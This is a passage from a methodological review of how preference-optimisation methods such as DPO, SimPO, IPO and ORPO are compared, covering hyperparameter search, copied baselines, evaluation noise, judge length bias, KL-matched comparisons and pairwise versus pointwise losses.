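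Both methods might have done better with a wider search range for beta. DPO lost in the two settings where its best beta was the lowest value searched, and won in the other two. SimPO's best beta was 2.5, the highest value searched, in all four settings, although Meng and colleagues had already reported success with 10. A wider range is unlikely to eliminate a 10-point gap like the one on Qwen2.5 Base, but it could easily reverse gaps of 0.5 to 2.6 points.

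*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler search, which compared learning rates at a beta of 0.2 and then betas at the best learning rate. It selected a beta of 0.2, the starting value, and the lowest learning rate in its range. The differences were modest in both stages, so a full grid might have found little more, but the search cannot rule out a better combination that it didn't test.

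### Baselines copied from earlier papers

Many researchers copy their baseline scores from an earlier paper instead of running the baselines themselves. This saves a lot of computing, and the copied scores may come from a more careful search than they could have run. But the baseline is then tuned over the earlier paper's search ranges, while the new method gets its own.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes most of the scores in its main table from the SimPO paper. Its method, Selective DPO, discards the half of the preference pairs that are hardest for a model to learn and trains with ordinary DPO on the rest. The paper reports win rates 9 to 16 points higher than DPO's. Those figures compare new Selective DPO runs, with a learning rate tuned over five values up to $3 \times 10^{-6}$, against copied DPO scores from a search that stopped at $10^{-6}$.

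The best learning rate for Selective DPO was $10^{-6}$, which Meng and colleagues had also tried, so the wider search range does not explain the win here. The training setups also differ in other ways, and rerunning DPO on the full data with the same code would show how much those differences matter.

Gao and colleagues did make that kind of comparison in a separate experiment with four models. They tuned the learning rate for DPO on all the data and used the same rate for the filtered data, which should favour DPO on all the data. Filtering still helped on every model. The evidence that filtering helps is therefore better than the evidence for a gain of 9 to 16 points.

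Rerunning a baseline does not guarantee a fair result either. Gao and colleagues listed learning rates of $8 \times 10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $6 \times 10^{-5}$ for training SimPO on Qwen2.5 7B. Unless these are misprints, the lowest is eight times the highest rate in the original SimPO search, and Selective DPO had rates of $10^{-6}$ and below on the same model.

Copying scores also makes separate papers less independent than they look. The comparison by Liao and colleagues, described earlier as a better test of adaptive beta, gives eight scores for DPO and SimPO that match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal place. Separately trained models would almost never agree that closely, so the scores are very probably copies. If so, RMiPO and Selective DPO both beat the same DPO models from 2024. If the search for those models didn't include low enough values of beta, both leads over DPO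 are too large for the same reason, and neither result corroborates the other.

Copying another paper's settings and retraining is a partial remedy, because good settings do not always transfer. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026) trained models of several sizes from one family with DPO, using a dense grid of settings. They conclude that researchers need to tune DPO for the particular model, dataset and evaluation. They also found that checkpoints saved partway through training give an early indication of which settings will do well, so a researcher could drop poor configurations and use the saved compute to search a wider range for the baseline.

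## Measurement error, judges and distance from the reference model

Even after a fair search, the chosen models' scores contain measurement error. A win rate on AlpacaEval 2 depends on the prompts, the sampled answers, the judge and the training seed. The standard error reported with a score usually covers only variation in the prompts and sampled answers.

### Where the error in a score comes from

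Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts. Write $A(x,\epsilon)$ for the score of model A on question $x$, where $\epsilon$ stands for the randomness in its answer:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term, data noise, arises because questions differ in difficulty, so another set of the same size would give a different average. The second, prediction noise, arises because a model answers the same question differently each time. Running one model five times on the same prompts measures only prediction noise.

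Other errors come from choices that a researcher normally makes once:

| Source of error | What a researcher must repeat to see it | Part of the usual standard error? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts | the test, on new prompts of the same kind | yes |
| Sampled answers | generation | yes |
| Judge model | judging, with a different judge | no |
| Decoding settings and prompt format | generation, with different settings | no |
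| Training seed | training | no |
| Choice of the best run | the whole search | no |

Generating several answers per prompt reduces only the prediction variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a test with right-or-wrong answers, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.

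Four answers to each of 805 prompts form 805 groups, so a formula that treats them as 3,220 independent results underestimates the standard error. The same happens when related questions are treated as independent. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, takes less computation than averaging several answers per question, but it may not make the score more precise. In Miller's true-or-false example, a temperature of zero turns a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and a 40% question into one it always gets wrong. The prediction noise disappears, but the data variance triples to 1/4. The score from one answer per question is therefore no more precise than before, and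 averaging several answers no longer helps.

### How certain is a gap of 3.8 points?

Take SimPO's 3.8-point lead over DPO on Llama 3 8B Base. For similar Llama models, Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.8 points in the length-controlled win rate. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.13$$

The gap is then about 3.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.0 points.

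The scores are not really independent, because both models answered the same prompts and the judge compared both with the same GPT-4 Turbo answers. A prompt on which GPT-4 Turbo did badly tends to raise both scores. A paired analysis takes the difference on each prompt, so this shared variation cancels. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts, Miller gives the paired standard error as

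$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | 3.8 points in standard errors | Smallest gap significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

Wang found that, as a rule of thumb across many benchmarks, the variance of a paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. Averaging several answers to each question can make a paired test much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired test can detect a difference of 11 points between two typical models, a paired test can detect 8 points, and a paired test with averaging can detect 2 to 4 points.

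Readers can rarely run a paired test because it requires each model's score on every prompt, and most papers print only averages. Length-controlled win rates come from a regression, so testing them takes an extra step. A researcher can draw 805 prompts at random with replacement, refit the regression for both models, record the gap between their win rates, and repeat this many times.

The standard error of 0.8 may also be too small. For Mistral 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report errors of only 0.06 to 0.15 points for length-controlled win rates, but about 1.2 to 1.3 for raw win rates. The length-controlled errors are probably so small because they measure how much the regression's predictions vary between prompts, which leaves out most of the noise in the judgments. With these errors, IPO's length-controlled lead over SimPO, 24.5% to 23.1%, is more than 12 standard errors. On the raw win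 rate, SimPO leads by 23.3% to 21.8%, which is less than one standard error. With the raw errors Meng and colleagues report for their own two models, 1.1 and 1.2 points, the 3.8-point gap would be 2.3 standard errors before pairing.

Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A correction of that size would reduce the unpaired figure from 3.4 to between 1.3 and 2.0. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, warns that when answers are sampled at random, rerunning a test can change a model's score by more than the published difference between two rival models.

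None of these figures covers variation between training runs. They indicate whether this SimPO model would beat this DPO model on new prompts, but a claim about the objectives has to hold when someone trains the models again. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the score across training seeds. If we treat the models' test errors as independent, the standard error of the gap with one run per method becomes $\sqrt{1.28 + 2s^2}$. The 3.8-point gap is then only 2 standard errors if $s$ is 1.1 points, and 1.2 standard errors if $s$ is 2 points.

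More prompts and paired tests leave the $2s^2$ term unchanged, so only more training runs can shrink it. With five seeds per method and $s$ at 2 points, the standard error falls from 3.0 to about 1.7. Researchers should also check that seeding works as intended, since the code can contain bugs, like the one in the OXRL codebase (see "Comparisons at fixed settings").

### Length control and other judge biases

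Repeating a test with the same judge does not reveal a bias in that judge. The best-known bias is a preference for long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how strong it was by varying the instructions given to GPT-4 Turbo. The model's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible.

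Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $M$, baseline $B$ and prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $M$ is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_M - \theta_B + \phi\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta L)}\right) + (\psi_M - \psi_B)\,\kappa_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of each model. $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\phi$ measures how much it affects the judge. The last term accounts for prompt difficulty, $\kappa_x$. To get the length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all prompts.

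For example, suppose the quality difference is −1, $\phi$ is 0.6 and the prompt term is zero. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted win rate is 37%. Without the length term it is 27%, so length accounted for 10 percentage points.

The correction works fairly well against simple padding. It narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement was not quite significant ($p = 0.07$).

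Length control can decide which method wins. After Meng and colleagues relabelled their Llama 3 Instruct data, SimPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, and its 5.5-point lead on the length-controlled measure came entirely from the adjustment. With Mistral Instruct, CPO beat DPO by 3.9 points on the raw win rate but lost by 3.0 points after length control, because its answers were 79% longer. CPO also scored highest among the Mistral Instruct methods on Arena-Hard, which had no length penalty.

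The regression estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long, so it also removes credit for useful detail that needs more words. Whether the adjusted ranking is right therefore depends on why the answers are longer. The estimate can also be poor if nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. The correction is therefore least reliable for methods that greatly change response length.

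Dubois and colleagues also mention other biases, such as judges' preferences for lists and for their own output. They do not correct for these, although adding terms to the regression could. They also tried three judges on the same models. All the win rates below are length-controlled and measured against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
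| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

The ranking of these models, which are far apart, is the same in every row, but the gaps between them vary. Mistral Large leads the older GPT-4 by 2.5 points with one judge, 7.7 with another and 11.2 when Mistral Large is the judge. DPO variants often differ by only a few points, so a change of judge could easily reverse their order. These measurements are from 2024, so a comparison that uses a newer judge needs its own check.

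Deliberate manipulation can inflate scores much more. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every prompt and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. Preference training is unlikely to produce such a text by accident, but the result shows that a model can score very high without giving any useful answer. A model trained on an AI judge's preferences may pick up milder habits that another AI judge also rewards. Agreement between two different judges, human ratings of a sample, or tasks with checkable answers would make a win more convincing.

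### Choosing the settings on the benchmark

A researcher who tries many configurations and reports the one with the best benchmark score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Suppose 12 configurations differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score has an independent error of 0.8 points. The best score is on average 2.1 points above the mean configuration, by the expected-maximum calculation in the previous section. The share of this that comes from error is

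$$\frac{0.8^2}{1^2 + 0.8^2} = 39\%$$

So the reported score is about 0.8 points too high, and with 48 configurations the excess would be about 1.1 points. The real inflation is somewhat smaller, because errors that affect every configuration equally, such as those from an easy set of prompts, do not influence which one is chosen.

Gorbatovski and colleagues selected settings by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the same measure that they report. They also give the average of each method's three best configurations, which indicates how much depends on a single run. These are the results for four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, where ORPO is their version with a separate SFT stage and a beta:

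| Method | Best configuration | Average of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | **28.25** | 25.67 |
| IPO | 28.18 | **27.07** |
| SimPO | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| DPO | 26.82 | 26.16 |

ORPO drops from first place to last. Its second- and third-best configurations averaged 24.4%, almost 4 points below the best. Luck is one explanation, but ORPO may also have a narrow range of good settings. The best ORPO configuration also came first on MT-Bench with a different judge, scoring 5.52 out of 10 against 5.31 for DPO and SimPO. This suggests that it really was good, but the evidence is weak because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and Meng and colleagues found that it separates methods poorly.

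A separate validation set avoids the inflation. The researcher scores every configuration on other prompts of the same kind, picks one for each method, and runs the benchmark once on the chosen models. Luck on the validation prompts may still lead to a poor choice, but it cannot raise the benchmark score. The validation set needs to be reasonably large, since the standard error with 200 prompts is about twice that with 805. The researcher can also split the benchmark in half, choosing configurations on one half and reporting scores on the other, but this makes the standard error of the reported score 40% larger.

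Validation should use generated answers, because measures that take less compute are poor substitutes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found little or no correlation for DPO between win rate and how often the implicit reward ranks a preference pair correctly. Training loss did no better. When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's gamma, ranking accuracy kept improving while the win rate rose and then fell.

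### Decoding settings and tokenisers

Decoding settings determine how a program turns a model's probabilities into text. On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for Mistral Base, 0.5 for Mistral Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama 3 Base and Llama 3 Instruct. The Llama 3 Base value came from the search with a DPO model mentioned earlier, which tried five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9.

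Using the temperature that works best for DPO for every method cannot explain SimPO's win over DPO, but it makes the other baselines' scores harder to interpret, since some might have done better at another temperature. Training can make a model's probabilities more or less concentrated, so the same temperature does not produce equally random text from every model. The alternative is to tune the temperature for each method on validation prompts and count those trials in the tuning budget.

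Other papers use different decoding settings. *RainbowPO* (2024) uses a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1, which limits each choice to the fewest most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 10%. That is often just one token, so the output is nearly deterministic. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9 and sampled from the 40 most likely tokens. If a score from one of these papers is copied into another's table, the comparison mixes the effect of the objective with that of the decoding settings.

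Even the code that prepares the prompt can affect a model's score. The released SimPO models for Llama 3 were built with the first version of Llama 3's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. With a later version, the inference library vLLM occasionally put two start tokens before a prompt instead of one. If a researcher downloads one of these models as a baseline and tests it with newer software, the extra token may lower the baseline's score but not that of the new model. Printing the token sequence for a few prompts is enough to catch the error.

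Reported results can also contain clerical errors. Meng and colleagues give Llama 3 Base results in a main table and a detailed one, and the scores of three methods are swapped between the two. CPO's length-controlled win rate is 10.8% in the main table but 12.3% in the detailed one, where 10.8% is RRHF's score. All three methods are far below DPO in both tables, so the mistake does not affect the comparison between SimPO and DPO.

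### Comparing methods at equal KL divergence

Comparing two carefully measured scores can still be misleading if one method has moved its model further from the reference than the other. Moving further from the reference helps at first and then does harm, a pattern called over-optimisation. A method might therefore score higher because its settings left its model at a better distance.

The remedy is to compare curves. A researcher trains each method at several values of beta, measures each model's KL divergence and quality, and plots one against the other. The horizontal axis must show the measured KL, because a smaller beta does not always produce more movement. To estimate KL, the researcher samples responses from the trained model and averages the log-ratio $h(y)$ from the first section over them. These invented win rates show what a single comparison can hide:

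| KL from the reference model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | **42** |
| 10 | 45 | **47** |
| 20 | **49** | 46 |
| 40 | **44** | 37 |

If A's default settings lead to a KL of 20 and B's to a KL of 40, A appears to win by 12 points. When each method is measured at its best KL, the difference is 2 points, and B is better for anyone who wants to stay close to the reference model. The highest score on a noisy curve needs to be measured again on fresh prompts, like any other score selected for being the highest.

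Rafailov and colleagues drew such curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC, an older method with a hinge loss. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven values of beta, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. All three objectives produced a hump, with win rates that rose and then fell as KL increased. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, this formula fitted the results:

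$$R(d) = d\,(p - q\log d)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks where $\log d = p/q - 1$, so if $p$ is 2.5 times $q$, the peak is at $d = 4.5$, a KL of about 20. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The data therefore do not show that this formula is the right one, and extrapolating from it is risky.

Results also depend on when the models are measured. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs that were free to move far from the reference model peaked after a quarter of the first epoch and then got worse. A comparison after a full epoch would penalise those runs for training too long, so the curves should include intermediate checkpoints.

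Rafailov and colleagues found IPO less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, partly on the evidence that it reached a lower KL at the same beta. This evidence is weak because beta has a different effect in each loss. The better evidence is the shape of the curves, which showed little or no decline for the largest IPO model. They also found that some curves cross. DPO with a length penalty did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL, even though its length-adjusted win rates were higher.

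The decline occurs partly because preference pairs leave much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, any model that does the same minimises the DPO loss. That includes a model that puts almost all its probability on the third response, which no judge saw.

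*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Online training repeatedly samples new responses from the current model, and a preference model trained on the original pairs picks the better one. Both versions used the same IPO loss, and a separate "golden" preference model judged the responses in place of humans. On all four datasets, the online version generally scored higher at the same KL and reached a higher peak score.

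The tuning makes this result stronger, because the losing offline method had the larger search. Tang and colleagues pooled the offline results from hyperparameter sweeps but kept one fixed configuration for the online version. However, KL does not measure compute. Online training needs an additional model and constant sampling, so a comparison at equal compute might have been closer.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes that offline methods use their KL budget less well because they see only responses from the fixed dataset and so regularise badly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the best KL budget as a function of the number of comparisons in the training data. A KL that suits one dataset may therefore be too large or too small for another, which is a further reason to plot the whole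 curve.

KL figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some are totals per response and others are averages per token. At 0.1 per token, the total is 30 for a 300-token response and 40 for a 400-token one. Meng and colleagues measured KL on the chosen responses in a held-out set, which gives a different quantity from KL measured on text generated by the trained model.

### Whether KL measures harmful drift

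One objection to this method is that KL counts every change in the output, harmful or not. If a model learns to open every answer with a phrase that the reference model used 1% of the time, KL rises by $\log 100 = 4.6$, although the answers are otherwise the same. If the model instead learns to always give a dangerous answer on 1% of prompts, where that answer previously had a probability of 0.001, the average KL rises by only $0.01 \times \log 1000 = 0.07$. Distance from a weak reference model may even be desirable. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is why a smaller beta improved Mistral Base despite a higher KL.

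The objection has experimental support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which introduced these curves, compares reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, where a reward model picks the best of several responses. Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-$n$ both to improve and to over-optimise, so the same KL corresponded to different degrees of optimisation in the two methods. Adding a KL penalty also did not improve the true quality reached at a given KL.

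The comparison does not require KL to measure harm, because the vertical axis measures quality separately. KL only measures how far each model moved from the reference model to reach that quality, in a unit that does not depend on any method's loss. The comparison works best for objectives trained on the same pairs from the same reference model. It is less convincing for methods as different as reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, where each method's peak quality is a better guide than scores at equal KL.

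The reply also assumes that the quality measure would detect the harm, but a chat benchmark may not. On Llama 3 Base, the SFT model solved 46.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, the DPO model 38.7% and the SimPO model 31.5%. SimPO scored 3.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but about 7 points lower on GSM8K, and neither the win rate nor the KL would reveal that deficit. The comparison has to include tests of the abilities that training might damage, with the score on each plotted against KL.

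## Comparisons that tune every method

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduce a method, and their authors have a reason to tune that method hardest. A few studies only compare existing methods and tune all of them. The most careful is by Gorbatovski and colleagues, who used about 651 GPU-days on eight objectives. They conclude that how a loss combines the two responses in a pair matters more than the score it gives each one.

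### Pairwise and pointwise losses

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's preference term are pairwise. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each response, so it keeps pushing one score up and the other down even when the gap is already large.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested those four pairwise losses and four that they class as pointwise. With $h$ for the log-ratio to the reference model, $o$ for the log-odds and $m = h_w - h_l$, as in the first section, the pointwise losses are:

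| Objective | Loss on one pair |
|---|---|
| APO-Zero (anchored preference optimisation) | $-\sigma(\beta h_w) + \sigma(\beta h_l)$ |
| NCA (noise contrastive alignment) | $-\log\sigma(\beta h_w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta h_w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta h_l)$ |
| Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) | $-\log\sigma(m) + \left(h_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(h_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ |
| ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) | $-\log\sigma(\beta o_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta o_l)$ |

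The study did not include KTO, but APO-Zero is, apart from a constant, KTO with the reference point $z_0$ fixed at zero and both weights set to 1. Cal-DPO is a hybrid because its first term is DPO's loss with a beta of 1. Its own beta only sets the targets for the two scores.

### Putting ORPO and ASFT in the same search space

ORPO and ASFT originally start from the base model and add the preference term to an SFT term, with no separate SFT stage and no beta. If either performs worse than DPO, the cause could be the loss function or the training procedure. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore ran SFT first and then trained on the preference term alone.

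Their argument for dropping the SFT term starts from an identity. Write $p_w = e^{a_w}$ and $p_l = e^{a_l}$ for the length-normalised probabilities of the two responses. ORPO's preference term is then

$$-\log\sigma(o_w - o_l) = -\log p_w - \log(1-p_l) + \log\big[p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big]$$

The first two terms on the right are ASFT's loss at a beta of 1, and the last is never positive, so ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's. Since $-\log p_w$ is the SFT term, adding a second copy looks redundant. This argument is convincing for ASFT but less so for ORPO, where the last term offsets the first two. Raising both log-odds by the same amount leaves ORPO's preference term unchanged, so that term alone does not keep the chosen response likely.

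The experiment is better evidence. It used Llama 3.1 8B and trained on UltraFeedback in both stages. The scores are the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard, in per cent.

| Training | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO, Arena-Hard | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then the loss with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
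| SFT, then the preference term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 |

DPO scored 23.4 and 17.5, about level with the converted ORPO. Starting from an SFT model did not help on its own (middle row). Scores improved only when the second stage also dropped the SFT term.

The search for the one-stage runs covered up to 24 combinations of learning rate, $\lambda$ and number of epochs, compared with three learning rates for the converted versions. But the best $\lambda$ was 1.0, the highest value tried. Dropping the SFT term amounts to making $\lambda$ extremely large, so a one-stage run with a higher $\lambda$ might have closed some of the gap.

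Gorbatovski and colleagues then added a beta that multiplies the log-odds. On Llama 3.1 8B, tuning it raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. They kept the learning rate at the value that worked best with a beta of 1, which if anything favours the version without tuning.

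The extra parameter changed the ranking. ORPO finished first among the eight methods on Llama 8B with 28.25%. Without the 3.46 points the parameter added, it would have scored about 24.8%, below DPO's 26.8%.

### Results by model and task

The main comparison covers three kinds of task. Llama 3.2 3B summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged 500 of the results. For chat, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had SFT on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 dialogues, then preference training on UltraFeedback. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were trained on step-by-step mathematics and scored on six tests with checkable answers. Within each setup, all eight methods started from the same SFT model.

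Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the search in the chat and summary setups as at least six betas and four learning rates per method, with some exceptions. These are the best scores in per cent, leaving out Mistral:

| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 3B (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat, 8B (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat, 8B (Arena-Hard) | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
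| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

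The methods perform similarly on the 3B models. On summaries, seven of the eight score within 2.4 points of each other and all above 90%, which leaves little room for any one to score much higher than the rest. On chat, the AlpacaEval 2 scores span about one point.

With Llama 8B, the two groups performed differently, with the pairwise methods averaging 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and the pointwise methods 22.6%. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one, though some margins were small. SimPO led Cal-DPO by only 23.1% to 22.5% on the length-controlled measure, but by 22.3% to 12.7% on Arena-Hard.

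In mathematics, the average gap is 0.8 points at 7B and 1.5 at 14B. The larger model's gap is clearest on two competition-style tests, MATH500 and AMC23, where all four pairwise methods lead. On the easier GSM8K, Cal-DPO scores highest of the eight methods, at 87.6%.

These comparisons vary both the type of loss and the type of score. A cleaner test uses the same score in both types of loss, as in a comparison of ORPO with ASFT, which both use the log-odds. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran two more such tests in mathematics, one with the score from AlphaPO and the other with the score from the "forward KL" version of f-DPO.

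| Score | Setup | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | Chat, 8B | 28.3 | 20.8 |
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | Maths, 14B | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | Maths, 7B | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| AlphaPO | Maths, 14B | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | Maths, 7B | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| Forward KL | Maths, 14B | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise form beats the pointwise form every time, which is the best evidence that the distinction itself matters. However, the best pointwise AlphaPO run at 14B used the lowest values tried for both its parameters, so a wider search might have improved it.

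The same table only partly supports the other half of the conclusion, that the choice of score is secondary. Log-ratios and log-odds performed equally well in the 14B mathematics setup, where DPO and ORPO both reached 32.8%. But the pairwise forward-KL loss was 4.4 points below DPO in that setup, about three times the average gap between pairwise and pointwise methods.

The results also don't show that the pairwise methods are equally good. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. But IPO, SimPO and ORPO all scored 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 8B. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so those leads could be noise, but the comparison could also have missed a real difference of 2 points.

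The ranking of methods also depends on the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data from 1% to 100% of UltraChat and kept each method's best settings from the main search. Every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score with about a tenth of the data. With only 3%, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, although it finished last with the full set. Retuning at each data size might have changed that ranking, since settings that suit a well-trained starting model may not suit a weaker one.

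### A p-value of 1 in 70

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to test the split between the groups. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into a first and second group of four. If the type of loss were unrelated to the scores, the actual division would be no more likely than any other to have the largest gap in average score. The p-value is the share of the 70 divisions in which the first group's average score exceeds the second's by at least as much as it does in the actual division.

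| Measure | Gap, Llama 3B | p | Gap, Llama 8B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The p-value of 0.014 is 1/70, the smallest this test can give. It means that all four pairwise methods scored higher than all four pointwise ones. A gap of 0.1 points would give the same p-value as a gap of 5 points if the order were the same. The p-value also reaches this minimum for the 3B chat models on two of the four measures, so their pairwise advantage is probably small rather than absent.

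The four results for Llama 8B all come from the same eight trained models, and the two AlpacaEval scores share the same judgments, so the results are not independent. The test also ignores variation between training runs. Replication in other setups is stronger evidence. The groups separate completely on Mistral and in the 14B mathematics averages, and the same calculation on the 7B mathematics averages gives 3/70, or 0.043.

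### How even the search was

The number of configurations varied a good deal between methods. For chat with Llama 8B, the lists in the paper's appendix give:

| Method | Betas | Highest beta divided by lowest | Learning rates | Configurations | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6 | 100 | 3 | 18 | $10^{-6}$ (highest) |
| IPO | 6 | 143 | 3 | 18 | $10^{-6}$ (highest) |
| SimPO | 7 | 100 | 1 | 7 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ (only one) |
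| ORPO | 6 | 40 | 4 | 24 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| APO-Zero | 7 | 200 | 4 | 28 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ (lowest) |
| NCA | 9 | 500 | 4 | 36 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ (lowest) |
| Cal-DPO | 6 | 60 | 4 | 24 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ (lowest) |
| ASFT | 6 | 40 | 4 | 24 | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The pointwise methods did worse than the pairwise ones despite having more configurations in total (112 against 67), which strengthens the main result. SimPO came within 0.6 points of first place on AlpacaEval 2 with only seven configurations. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave it a single learning rate because Meng and colleagues had already tuned it on the same datasets at that scale. They also left out the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO because both methods got steadily worse as the rate fell.

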